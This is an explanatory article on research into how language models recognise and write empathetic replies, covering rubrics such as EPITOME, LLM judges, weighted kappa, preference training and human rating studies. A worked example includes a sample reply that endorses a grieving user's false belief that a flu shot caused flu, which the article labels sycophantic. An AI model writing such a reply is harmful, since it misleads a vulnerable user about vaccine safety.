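# Whether language models recognise and produce empathetic responses

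## What it means to recognise and to produce empathy in text

Large language models are programs that are trained on very large collections of text and generate text in reply to a written message. People write to them about bereavement, illness and quarrels as well as facts, and researchers have tested for several years how well such programs identify a writer's feelings and respond to them. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) describes both lines of work as well established, especially since two public datasets appeared: Empathic Reactions (2018), for detecting empathy in writing, and EmpatheticDialogues (2019), for generating empathetic replies.

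### One message, three tasks

Suppose a user sends a model this message:

> My grandmother died of flu on Sunday and I can't stop crying. I drove her to get her flu shot two weeks ago, and the shot gave her the flu.

The user is grieving, and is also wrong about the vaccine. Injected flu vaccines contain no live virus and cannot give anyone flu.

A researcher can ask the model to name what the user feels, usually by choosing from a fixed list, and count how often its choice matches a label that human experts agreed on. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 62 emotions. In one of its easier items, a newcomer to a big city writes that colleagues stop talking when the writer comes near, and the expected answer is loneliness. In a harder one, a woman has caught her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend, and she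 ends the conversation by asking whether he would like her to leave them to it. She phrases this as an offer, but the expected answer is dissatisfaction or anger. The message about the grandmother expresses grief openly, but the reader has to infer guilt from "I drove her". If the experts had settled on both labels, a model that picked only grief would get no credit, because Lv and colleagues count exact matches.

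The researcher can instead show the model the message and an existing reply, and ask how empathetic the reply is. A model prompted to score or compare replies in this way is an *LLM judge*. The prompt normally contains a rubric, such as the question "To what extent did the supporter validate their partner's emotions?" This question comes from one of four rubrics that Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) gave to experts, crowdworkers and models in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Researchers check a judge by comparing its scores with people's, often using *weighted kappa*. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. The quadratic weights that Kumar and colleagues use penalise a two-point difference from the expert's score four times as much as a one-point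 difference.

The model can also write the reply itself. This task has no answer key, so someone has to score the reply with a rubric or compare two replies and pick the better one.

*Recognition* covers naming the feeling in a user's message and judging a reply to it, and *production* covers writing a reply. A model can name grief from the message alone, but judging a reply requires some idea of how it would strike the user, so it matters which kind of recognition a study tested.

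### The trouble with "cognitive" and "affective"

Many papers divide the subject differently, into cognitive and affective empathy. These terms come from psychology, where their meaning is fairly stable. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions, in which cognitive empathy is understanding another person's feelings or situation and affective empathy is resonating with them emotionally. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023), a systematic review, shortens these to "I understand what you feel" and "I feel what you feel".

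The terms "cognitive empathy" and "affective empathy" change meaning when researchers apply them to language models, and papers differ on how. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) studies how a model carries emotional information from a message into its answer. It uses "cognitive" for representing the user's emotion and "affective" for generating a suitable response. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025), which varies the age, gender and culture of an imagined user, does the reverse. It tests affective empathy by having the model predict the emotion, and cognitive empathy by having it write a response. A model that names grief correctly but consoles badly would therefore be strong on cognitive empathy and weak on affective empathy by the first paper's definitions, and the reverse by the second's.

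The swap has some basis. Malik and colleagues cite Lahnala and colleagues for their definitions, and Lahnala and colleagues list emotion recognition among the processes that emotional empathy can involve. But they also put actively inferring someone's mental state under cognitive empathy, so a model that names the feeling behind a message could plausibly belong under either heading. Lahnala and colleagues' review also suggests that the field had agreed on little. Of the 48 papers whose descriptions of empathy they classified, 28 gave no definition, left the reader to infer one from the task, or offered one too vague to separate empathy from related concepts. The terms "recognition" and "production" at least name what the model does.

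Affective empathy in the psychologist's sense requires a feeling, but every test described so far looks only at text, so a model would get the same mark for the same words whether or not it felt anything. Lv and colleagues state flatly that these systems lack subjective experience, though nothing in their benchmark tests that. van Duijn and colleagues treat whether a model feels anything as a separate question from whether its reply reads as caring, and Kumar and colleagues deliberately evaluate empathic communication rather than empathy as a trait. Even Bollepally and colleagues, who examine a model's internal activity, call their comparison with human empathy functional and do not claim that the model has human-like feelings. Text also leaves out tone of voice, facial expression and posture, which convey much of the emotion when people talk in person.

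### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

EPITOME is a widely used rubric for rating empathy in written replies. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) developed it with clinical psychologists in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, adapting older scales, several of them from face-to-face therapy. They wanted to study online peer support, where one person posts about a difficulty and an untrained stranger answers. A reply gets 0, 1 or 2 on each of three components, for no, weak or strong communication of that component.

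*Emotional reactions* express the responder's own warmth, compassion or concern. *Interpretations* communicate an understanding of what the other person feels or is going through. *Explorations* ask about feelings and experiences that the post leaves out. Sharma and colleagues illustrate all of them with replies to someone who has written that they are about to have an anxiety attack:

| Component | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
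|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Strong empathetic replies differ from weak ones mostly in specificity. "I understand how you feel" would fit any post, while "This must be terrifying" names a feeling the writer has inferred from this one. A reply that only gives advice ("Try talking to friends") or states a fact scores 0 on every component.

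People's replies rarely score high on empathy. Annotators found a strong emotional reaction in 461 of 7,062 replies from the peer-support network TalkLife, and no interpretation in 5,533.

An EPITOME score measures *expressed empathy*, which is the empathy a reader finds in the words when applying a rubric. *Perceived empathy* is how far the person who receives the reply feels understood and cared for, and only that person can report it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ, and say they did not collect ratings from the people seeking help because of the ethical risks. Rubrics' names don't reliably show which kind they measure. One of the four that Kumar and colleagues compare is called "Perceived Empathy", but most of its questions ask an outside annotator to guess how the reply would make the recipient feel.

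Studies also label the components of EPITOME differently. Sharma and colleagues class emotional reactions as emotional empathy, and interpretations and explorations as cognitive empathy, whereas Malik and colleagues use all three to measure cognitive empathy.

### Validation and endorsement

The message about the grandmother asks for two things at once, comfort and (whether or not the user wants it) a correction. *Validation* means telling a person that their feeling is understandable. *Endorsement* means telling them that their belief is true or that their conduct was right. In ordinary talk the two run together, because agreeing with someone is a cheap way of seeming to understand them. A reply can do one without the other:

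| | False belief corrected | False belief not corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling acknowledged | Reply 1: "I'm so sorry about your grandmother. It makes sense that you keep going back over that drive. But the shot didn't give her flu: there is no live virus in it. You took her there to protect her." | Reply 2: "I'm so sorry about your grandmother. It makes sense that you keep going back over that drive. You couldn't have known that the shot would give her flu." |
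| Feeling not acknowledged | Reply 3: "Flu shots can't cause flu, because they contain no live virus. Protection takes about two weeks to build up, so she may have caught the virus from someone before then." | Reply 4: "Report the reaction to the clinic that gave her the shot, and ask for the batch number." |

Replies 1 and 2 open with the same two sentences, which contain all of their validation. The two replies are about equally *warm*, meaning that a reader would infer friendliness and good intent from either. Reply 2 then endorses the false belief by taking it for granted. This makes it *sycophantic*, meaning that it endorses or flatters the user where accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. Reply 4 takes the same false belief for granted but says nothing kind, so a reply can endorse a false belief without being warm.

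A milder reply could also leave the belief uncorrected by stopping after the two shared sentences and not mentioning the vaccine. It would validate the grief without endorsing the belief. Whether that is good enough depends on the occasion. A friend at the funeral might reasonably let the subject drop for a week, but a model may not get a second conversation, and the user may be deciding whether to have a flu shot next winter.

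On EPITOME, Replies 1 and 2 would score about the same, since they express the same concern and understanding. Replies 3 and 4 would both score zero, although one is correct and the other tells the user to report an event that did not happen. The other common rubrics separate the table's columns no better. Kumar and colleagues print all 21 questions from their four rubrics, and none asks whether the reply's claims are true. The closest asks whether the language "seemed accurate", but it is part of an item on fluency. Another asks how far the reply would make the person feel affirmed, and on that question a rater could reasonably score Reply 2 above Reply 1. This is not a flaw in the rubrics, since they were designed to measure empathy and not to check facts. But a study that reports only empathy scores doesn't show which of the two replies its model tends to write.

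### How preferences become scores

Initial training teaches a model to continue a text, and developers then train it further to answer people. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example replies by raising the probability of each successive token (a word or part of one). *Preference-based training* works on whole replies and makes the model more likely to produce replies like those that raters or users approved of or preferred in comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to stop overthinking it. The other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick practice run before bed. Fine-tuning on the warmer answer would teach a model to reproduce text like it. A recorded preference for it over the blunt answer would also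 indicate what to avoid. Lambert credits the preference stage with much of the warm, engaging manner that people now expect from these systems.

To train on comparisons, or to rank models with them, one has to turn a pile of verdicts of the form "A beat B" into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor has a score r, and the probability that A wins is

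P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

When researchers rank models, A and B are whole models, and r is a model's general strength. They collect many comparisons between replies to the same prompts, then find the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Most publish the result on the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts strengths to this scale by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding 1,500. On that scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons, and one that leads by 400 wins ten out of eleven.

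One can also update Elo ratings after every comparison, as *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) does. Each rating moves by 32 times the difference between the actual result and the result expected from the two models' ratings. If the models have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains 3 points for winning and drops 29 for losing.

An Elo score depends on which models were compared and who compared them. The average ratings that Lv and colleagues report for emotional dialogue, from about 825 to 1,263, are therefore not usefully comparable with a table that centres on 1,500. A high rating means that a model's replies were judged better than those of its rivals, even if all of them were poor.

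In training, the same formula applies to single replies. A and B are now two answers to one message, and r is the score each gets from a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on people's preferences. For every pair, they take the probability that the formula gives to the reply the rater chose, and penalise the network by the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply was given a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it was given 27%. Each adjustment raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's. Further training then changes the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

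*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this procedure and notes that they often fail in practice. The two that bear directly on empathy are that a single number captures everything in a preference and that it makes no difference who the rater was. Suppose one rater picks Reply 1 because it is true, and another picks Reply 2 because it is gentler on someone in mourning. The training data then contain one vote for each reply but neither rater's reason.

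## How accurately models recognise feelings and judge replies

### Naming feelings on tests written for people

Psychologists test how well people understand emotions by asking questions about short stories, each with a fixed answer, and researchers can give models the same questions. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the test designers' original trials.

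Only two of the five tests ask for the name of a feeling. Most items in the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) describe a situation in two or three sentences and offer five emotion words. In one, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The stories in GEMOK-Blends, a test from Geneva, are longer. Their characters feel two emotions together or in succession, so the options are pairs. The remaining tests are about handling feelings:

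| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The likeliest emotion | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The likeliest pair of emotions | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in difficulty | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts the test-taker would have | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | What the test-taker would do about another person's feelings | 20% | 45% | 75% |

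The two GECo tests probably exaggerate the models' lead. They ask people what they themselves would think or do at work, so someone who admits to brooding over a boss's criticism loses marks for being honest. On GECo Regulation, two of the four thoughts are always helpful, so picking two at random would earn 50% on average, and the human test-takers did little better. Schlegel and colleagues report that the models were told to choose the correct option, and models have no work experience of their own to report. The STEU and GEMOK-Blends are fairer comparisons because they ask about a character in a story, and the models led by 18 points on each.

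The models may have been trained on some of these items. The full STEU and GEMOK-Blends are online, and a model that had memorised them could answer correctly without understanding emotion. Schlegel and colleagues' second experiment partly addresses this concern. They had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with its own answers, and other people found no close counterpart in the originals for 88% of the new scenarios. On the new STEU, people chose the model's answer 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the official answer on a short form of the original. On the new GEMOK-Blends, they chose the model's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 68% for the official answer. Some of those items may have been hard, and the model's answer may have been wrong on others.

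The models' lead also depends on which people they are compared with. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave the STEU to eleven models between June and November 2024 and compared them with psychology students in Sydney. The students had averaged 71%, well above the 60% in Schlegel and colleagues' comparison group. GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. Only GPT-4o beat the students by a clear margin on this test, although Williams and Rosman write that large models consistently outperformed humans, including psychology students. Three of the small models, TinyLlama, Phi-2 and Falcon-7B, scored between 15% and 24%, about what guessing would give.

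Williams and Rosman also used the Strange Stories test, in which the test-taker explains in free text the thinking behind a white lie, a double bluff, a misunderstanding or an attempt at persuasion. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on all four. The human scores came from children, and the best group were eight-year-olds in Britain, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with adults. On a test with pictures of eyes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 40%, so a good score on written stories doesn't guarantee a good score on faces.

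### What a fixed list of answers leaves out

A test item based on the message about the grandmother and the flu shot would have to include guilt among the options, which would give away the inference that makes the message hard to read. Nobody supplies such a list in a conversation. The user may also feel something that isn't among a test's options, or feel two things of which only one needs a reply.

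The answer keys are also less certain than percentage scores make them seem. The STEU takes its answers from appraisal theory, which ties each emotion to a way of interpreting an event, such as whether the person wanted it and who caused it. A correct answer is therefore what the theory predicts for a typical person. A real writer may feel differently, as Alfonso might if he had liked his supervisor.

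Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete, and that a good listener uses what the other person said earlier. They add that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so an answer that counts as right there may be wrong elsewhere. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* reports that the performance of GPT-3.5, a much older model, on STEU items depended on which of three prompts it received, one of which told it to appraise the situation before answering. The scores in the table are best read as evidence that models knew by 2024 which feelings usually go with which situations. A model needs that knowledge to read a user's message, but it may not be enough.

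### Asking a model about its own feelings

Williams and Rosman also gave their models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people rate how often statements about sympathy and concern apply to them. They told the models to answer as if evaluating their own emotional experience. Undergraduates had averaged about 45 points. GPT-4o got 14, the highest score of any model, and five models got zero. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have far less affective empathy than people, and attribute the gap to the models' lack of genuine emotional experience.

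The scores themselves are also odd. Half of the questionnaire's 16 statements describe coldness, such as irritation when someone cries, and are scored in reverse, so someone who answered "never" to everything would get 32 out of 64. To score zero, a model would have to give the coldest possible answer to every statement. It seems more likely that the models declined to answer, as chatbots often do when asked about their feelings, and that refusals were scored as zero.

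A high score would have been weak evidence too. Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, and a model that has learned to deny having emotions will score low however well it recognises feelings in a message. The same model, told to play a devoted nurse, would presumably score higher, though it would be no better at spotting guilt in "I drove her". Williams and Rosman note that psychologists doubt whether such questionnaires capture the sharing of feelings even in people. The questionnaire also doesn't involve reading or answering anyone's message, so it measures neither recognition nor production.

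### How weighted kappa works

Replies have no answer key like the STEU's, so a judge's accuracy has to mean its agreement with people. The formula for weighted kappa, with quadratic weights, is

κw = 1 − Σ wij Oij / Σ wij Eij, with wij = (i − j)²

Oij is the share of replies that the expert scored i and the model scored j. Eij is the share expected if the two scored independently, which is the share the expert scored i times the share the model scored j. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two raters' scores to the average squared difference that chance would produce.

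Suppose an expert uses EPITOME to score ten replies for interpretations, giving four 0s, four 1s and two 2s. The model gives the same scores except that it rates one of the 0s and one of the 2s as 1. Its totals are three 0s, six 1s and one 2.

- The observed average is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, because two replies differ by one point each.
- The chance average adds up the six ways of disagreeing. For example, an expert's 0 meets a model's 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.6, which contributes 0.24, and an expert's 2 meets a model's 0 with probability 0.2 × 0.3, which contributes 0.06 × 4 = 0.24. All six come to 0.92.
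- Kappa is 1 − 0.2/0.92, or about 0.78.

The raters agree exactly on 80% of the replies. Agreement would still be 80% if the model had rated one of the 0s as 2 and one of the 2s as 0, but kappa would be only 0.29 because both ratings would be off by two points.

### Models compared with communication experts

Kumar and colleagues used this measure on 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset came with one of the four rubrics, which together contain 21 questions that the researchers call components. People wrote all the supportive replies. Some conversations consisted of a Reddit post and a single answer, while others were four-minute chats in which a volunteer tried to support a simulated partner with a worry about work.

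Three experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered all the questions for each conversation. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, had already answered the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered them too, but the main results are for Gemini alone.

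Median agreement (kappa) across the 21 components was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and the model. For crowdworkers and experts, the preprint gives a median of 0.33 in its results, which matches the 21 values it tabulates, but 0.20 in its discussion. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts and much better than non-experts.

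The medians, 0.60 for the model and 0.58 for the experts, don't show that the model was a better judge than an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another in pairs, but compared the model with the middle score of the three experts. The middle score is easier to match than a single expert's score because it removes much of what is peculiar to any one expert. An expert compared with the consensus of the others would probably also have scored above 0.58.

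Some of the model's lead over the crowdworkers may come from its prompt, which contained several pages of advice on empathic listening, based on the researchers' reading of the literature, and three example conversations with expert scores. Kumar and colleagues reply that training didn't close the gap for people. The crowdworkers who scored the EPITOME conversations had received up to an hour of training, and they still agreed with the experts less than the model did on two of the three components. But that training was general and didn't show them these particular experts' scores, as the model's prompt did.

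Reliability also depends on the choice of model. In a supplementary comparison using the same style of prompt, the median across components was 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's figure is lower than the 0.60 in the main results, so the main result may also depend on details of the set-up. A developer who swaps one judge for another can't assume that the published reliability still applies.

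### Why F1 scores mislead here

Studies of LLM judges often treat the experts' scores as correct and report F1, a measure borrowed from classification. For each score, precision is the fraction of replies given that score by the judge that the experts scored the same way. Recall is the fraction of replies given that score by the experts that the judge scored the same way. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and researchers usually average it over all scores or merge the scores into two groups and report it for those.

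A judge can get a high F1 score without distinguishing harmless replies from cruel ones. If nine of ten replies are harmless and one is cruel, a judge that labels all ten harmless has an F1 of 0.95 for "harmless", but a kappa of 0 because it gives every reply the same label.

F1 can also make a good judge look bad, since it treats a score that is one point out as completely wrong. The problem is worst on long scales. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the experts' average F1 was 63.9 (out of 100) on EPITOME's three-point scale but 32.0 on the seven-point scale of the Perceived Empathy rubric, though they agreed with one another more on the latter, as measured by kappa. Researchers can avoid the problem by merging a scale into "low" and "high", but then the result depends on where they divide it. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowdworkers on whether a reply would make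 someone feel accepted, F1 was 16.4 on the full scale and ranged from 45 to 94.7 after merging.

### What the model judges well and what it misses

The medians hide large differences between components. These are some of the kappas:

| Component (rubric) | Between pairs of experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
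| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.74–0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.26–0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.51–0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The model did best on components that are explicit in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, which experts also find easy. Across all 21 components, the model's agreement with the experts tended to be higher where the experts agreed more among themselves (a correlation of 0.67). This correlation was much weaker for the crowdworkers (0.17). Where experts disagree, as they do about whether a reply communicates understanding, it isn't clear what a correct judgement would be, so a low kappa reflects the ambiguity of the question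 as much as the judge's ability.

The experts agreed with one another moderately well about which supporters had dismissed their partner's feelings, but Gemini's scores agreed little with theirs. In the supplementary comparison, all three models had kappas between 0.05 and 0.14 on this component, whether they answered directly or reasoned step by step first. Dismissive replies may have been rare among the 50 conversations, which would make any kappa unreliable, but the experts scored the same conversations and still agreed moderately well.

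A judge can't always tell a comforting reply from a dismissive one by its wording alone. When a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive because it turned one person's trouble into something that happens to everyone. Yet the prompt that Kumar and colleagues gave the model recommends "We all need help sometimes" as a way of normalising a struggle. Both sentences appeal to what everybody goes through, so a judge has to work out whether the appeal comforts this person or closes the subject.

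This failure matters more than a low score on, say, fluency. A company that uses a judge to monitor a support chatbot mainly wants to find replies that could do harm, such as telling a despairing user that everyone feels like that sometimes. The same judge would reliably detect whether the chatbot asked questions. If the company averaged all the components into one empathy score, good marks for questions could hide the dismissive replies, and training the chatbot on that score would do nothing to reduce them.

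### Crowdworkers, experts and the people seeking support

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. On EPITOME, they found strong interpretations in half of the conversations, while the experts found them in a fifth. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter was validating the partner's feelings or showing understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters reward good intentions while experts score the words. The model also scored somewhat higher than the experts, with averages that typically fell between those of the two groups.

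For 6 of the 21 components, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, for instance on how understood or cared for they felt. Their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11), which suggests that crowdworkers aren't simply bad at judging replies.

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading much into this. People who have just received a kind message from a stranger may feel obliged to rate it highly, and crowdworkers may feel a similar pressure. The two groups' ratings would then be similar because both groups inflate their scores, rather than because they notice the same things.

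The arithmetic supports part of this explanation. Quadratically weighted kappa can also be written as

κw = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + d²)

where d is the gap between the two raters' average scores. Suppose recipients rate three replies 5, 6 and 7, and an expert rates the same replies 3, 4 and 5. They put the replies in exactly the same order, but kappa is only 0.25, because the expert is two points stricter throughout. Strictness alone could therefore pull the experts' figure down.

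Shared inflation can't explain the crowdworkers' kappa of 0.33, though. If two groups gave high scores independently of each other, their covariance and kappa would both be zero, however similar their averages. The 0.33 means that crowdworkers tended to give higher scores to the replies that recipients rated higher. Shared inflation could explain the whole difference between 0.33 and the experts' 0.11 only if the experts' scores tracked the recipients' just as closely but were much lower. Assuming equal spreads of scores, and no gap in averages between crowdworkers and recipients, the experts' average would have to be about two standard deviations lower. That is possible on a seven-point scale where recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7. Comparing rank orders would show whether strictness explains the difference, because rank orders aren't affected by it.

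Until someone makes that comparison, we can call the model judge fairly accurate only about expressed empathy as communication experts define it. Its ability to predict perceived empathy is doubtful, because its agreement with the crowdworkers, who were closer to the recipients, was between 0.06 and 0.13 on the same six components. Which standard is better depends on the purpose. The grieving user, for example, might well feel more cared for by the reply that accepts the false story about the vaccine.

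### Judging replies that models wrote

Kumar and colleagues' judges scored only replies by people, but developers mostly want to use judges on replies by models. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, tested judges on model replies with a set of ratings called MentalAlign-70k. They used 1,000 single messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine replies by different models. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, including empathy, safety and guidance, without knowing who or what had written them. Four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) also scored them, each giving 70,000 ratings.

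All four judges overrated empathy compared with the experts, whose average score was about 4.0. The gap ranged from 0.58 points for o4-mini to 0.82 for GPT-4o. Scores for most other attributes were less inflated, and Claude rated informativeness slightly lower than the experts did.

Badawi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which has a maximum of 1 and, like kappa, compares disagreement with the spread of the scores. On empathy, the judges got between 0.84 and 0.91 on a version that ignores any constant difference in generosity, and between 0.29 and 0.50 on a stricter version that counts it. They infer that a judge that gives inflated scores can still rank replies well, and that subtracting the inflation could correct some of its scores. They are more cautious about empathy, where the estimates are imprecise. GPT-4o's 0.84, for example, has a 95% confidence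 interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

These correlations use each model's average over 1,000 conversations, so they show whether a judge can tell which of several models is more empathetic overall. Averaging cancels most of the judge's mistakes on particular replies. The same paper's mean squared errors for empathy, which indicate how large those mistakes are, range from 1.12 to 1.39, or a typical error of 1.1 to 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Subtracting each judge's average inflation would still leave an error of nearly 0.9. A judge like GPT-4o, which gave an average empathy score of 4.78 out of 5, also leaves little room to recover finer distinctions. So a judge that can compare two chatbots over many conversations may be too unreliable to decide whether a particular reply should go to a user.

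Badawi and colleagues' results also agree with Kumar and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably spotted practical advice. Badawi and colleagues' four judges ranked the models consistently on guidance, meaning whether a reply offers next steps (correlations of 0.85 to 0.95). On safety, the correlations fell to between 0.26 and 0.69, with very wide intervals.

Safety was nonetheless the attribute on which every judge had its smallest squared error. The two results are compatible because nearly all the replies got high safety scores. The experts' average score was between 4.46 and 4.96 for all nine models, and the judges' averages were between 4.85 and 4.97. A judge that gives almost every reply a 5 will usually be close to the experts' scores, but it will rarely identify a reply that a clinician would have stopped.

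## How people rate the empathetic replies models write

To test how empathetic models' replies are, researchers usually start with someone's short account of a difficulty and collect two replies, one from a person and one from a model. Raters read the account and score each reply for empathy, often from 1 to 5. In a blind test, they don't know whether a person or a model wrote each reply. In other versions, each reply is labelled as coming from a person or a model, and the label may be false. Most raters are paid strangers, so their scores show how empathetic a reply seems to an onlooker. Only a few experiments ask the person who wrote the account to rate the replies.

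Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, ran an early blind test with 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. A research assistant with training in psychology wrote a reply of 100 to 150 words to each post, aiming to say whatever would best help the poster feel better. The researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral to act as a peer supporter and write an empathic reply of the same length. The 192 raters gave the human replies an average of 3.41 out of 5. Mistral averaged 3.70, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 both averaged 4.09. In a second study, which had no human replies, 202 raters scored the models' replies to 120 posts, and the models' averages were almost the same as in the first.

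The first study had only one human writer, so it can't show whether models beat people in general or just this assistant. Scores also depended on the prompt. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a very low level of empathic understanding, its average fell to 2.21. Asking for a very high level raised the average by only 0.05 points over the ordinary prompt, which already requested empathy. Most later experiments also request empathy, so they show what models can write when asked for it, not necessarily how they reply to a user who simply describes a bad day.

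### Selected writers and crisis responders

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4 with stronger human writers. They wrote ten first-person accounts, five happy and five unhappy, and ran four experiments with a total of 556 participants. For the first two experiments, ten online workers replied to every account, and the researchers used the replies from the five workers whom a panel ranked as most compassionate. For the other two, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. The researchers did not select among GPT-4's replies in any of the experiments.

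In the blind half of the third experiment, GPT-4's replies scored 0.83 points higher than the crisis responders' on a five-point compassion scale, and raters preferred them 74% of the time. In all four experiments, GPT-4's lead was larger on unhappy accounts than on happy ones. The crisis responders did no better than the selected online workers. This may be because they are trained for telephone calls, where they can hear the caller and adjust, whereas here they wrote single paragraphs to fictional people. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 or the crisis responders would handle a call better.

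Models have done better in other comparisons. Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared chatbot answers with answers doctors had posted on a Reddit medical forum, and Lee and colleagues put the chatbot's lead in empathy at about 1.5 points out of 5. But the doctors were volunteering their spare time and may have meant only to inform.

Still, studies consistently favour AI replies over human ones. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews. In the first, all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with an average lead of 0.54 standard deviations. In the second, 13 of 15 studies favoured AI. If scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, the first review's average lead means that a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

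### What an AI label changes

People rate the same reply lower when they think a machine wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues gave people model-written replies and varied only the stated author. According to Hebrew University's announcement of the paper (2025), over 6,000 participants across nine studies found the replies more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a person had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants also gave lower ratings to replies attributed to a person if they suspected that AI had helped.

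Telling readers that AI helped write a reply may lower its empathy ratings as much as telling them that AI wrote all of it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that readers rated medical advice labelled "human" as more empathic than advice labelled "AI", by 0.27 standard deviations, and more empathic than advice labelled "human + AI", by 0.26.

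An experiment has to vary both the text and the label saying who wrote it to compare their effects. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) varied both in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, using 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of them written by GPT-4. They chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. Each participant read five. Beforehand, one group was told that people had written them all, and another that AI had. The first experiment also had a third group, which was told nothing about the author.

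Among the 641 participants in that experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 4.08 for detecting the friend's emotional state, compared with 3.56 for the human advice, and it scored higher under every label. It did not score reliably higher on whether the author seemed to have similar feelings or experiences. The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. The AI label lowered a text's ratings by 0.31 points on overall quality and 0.33 on seeming to share the feeling.

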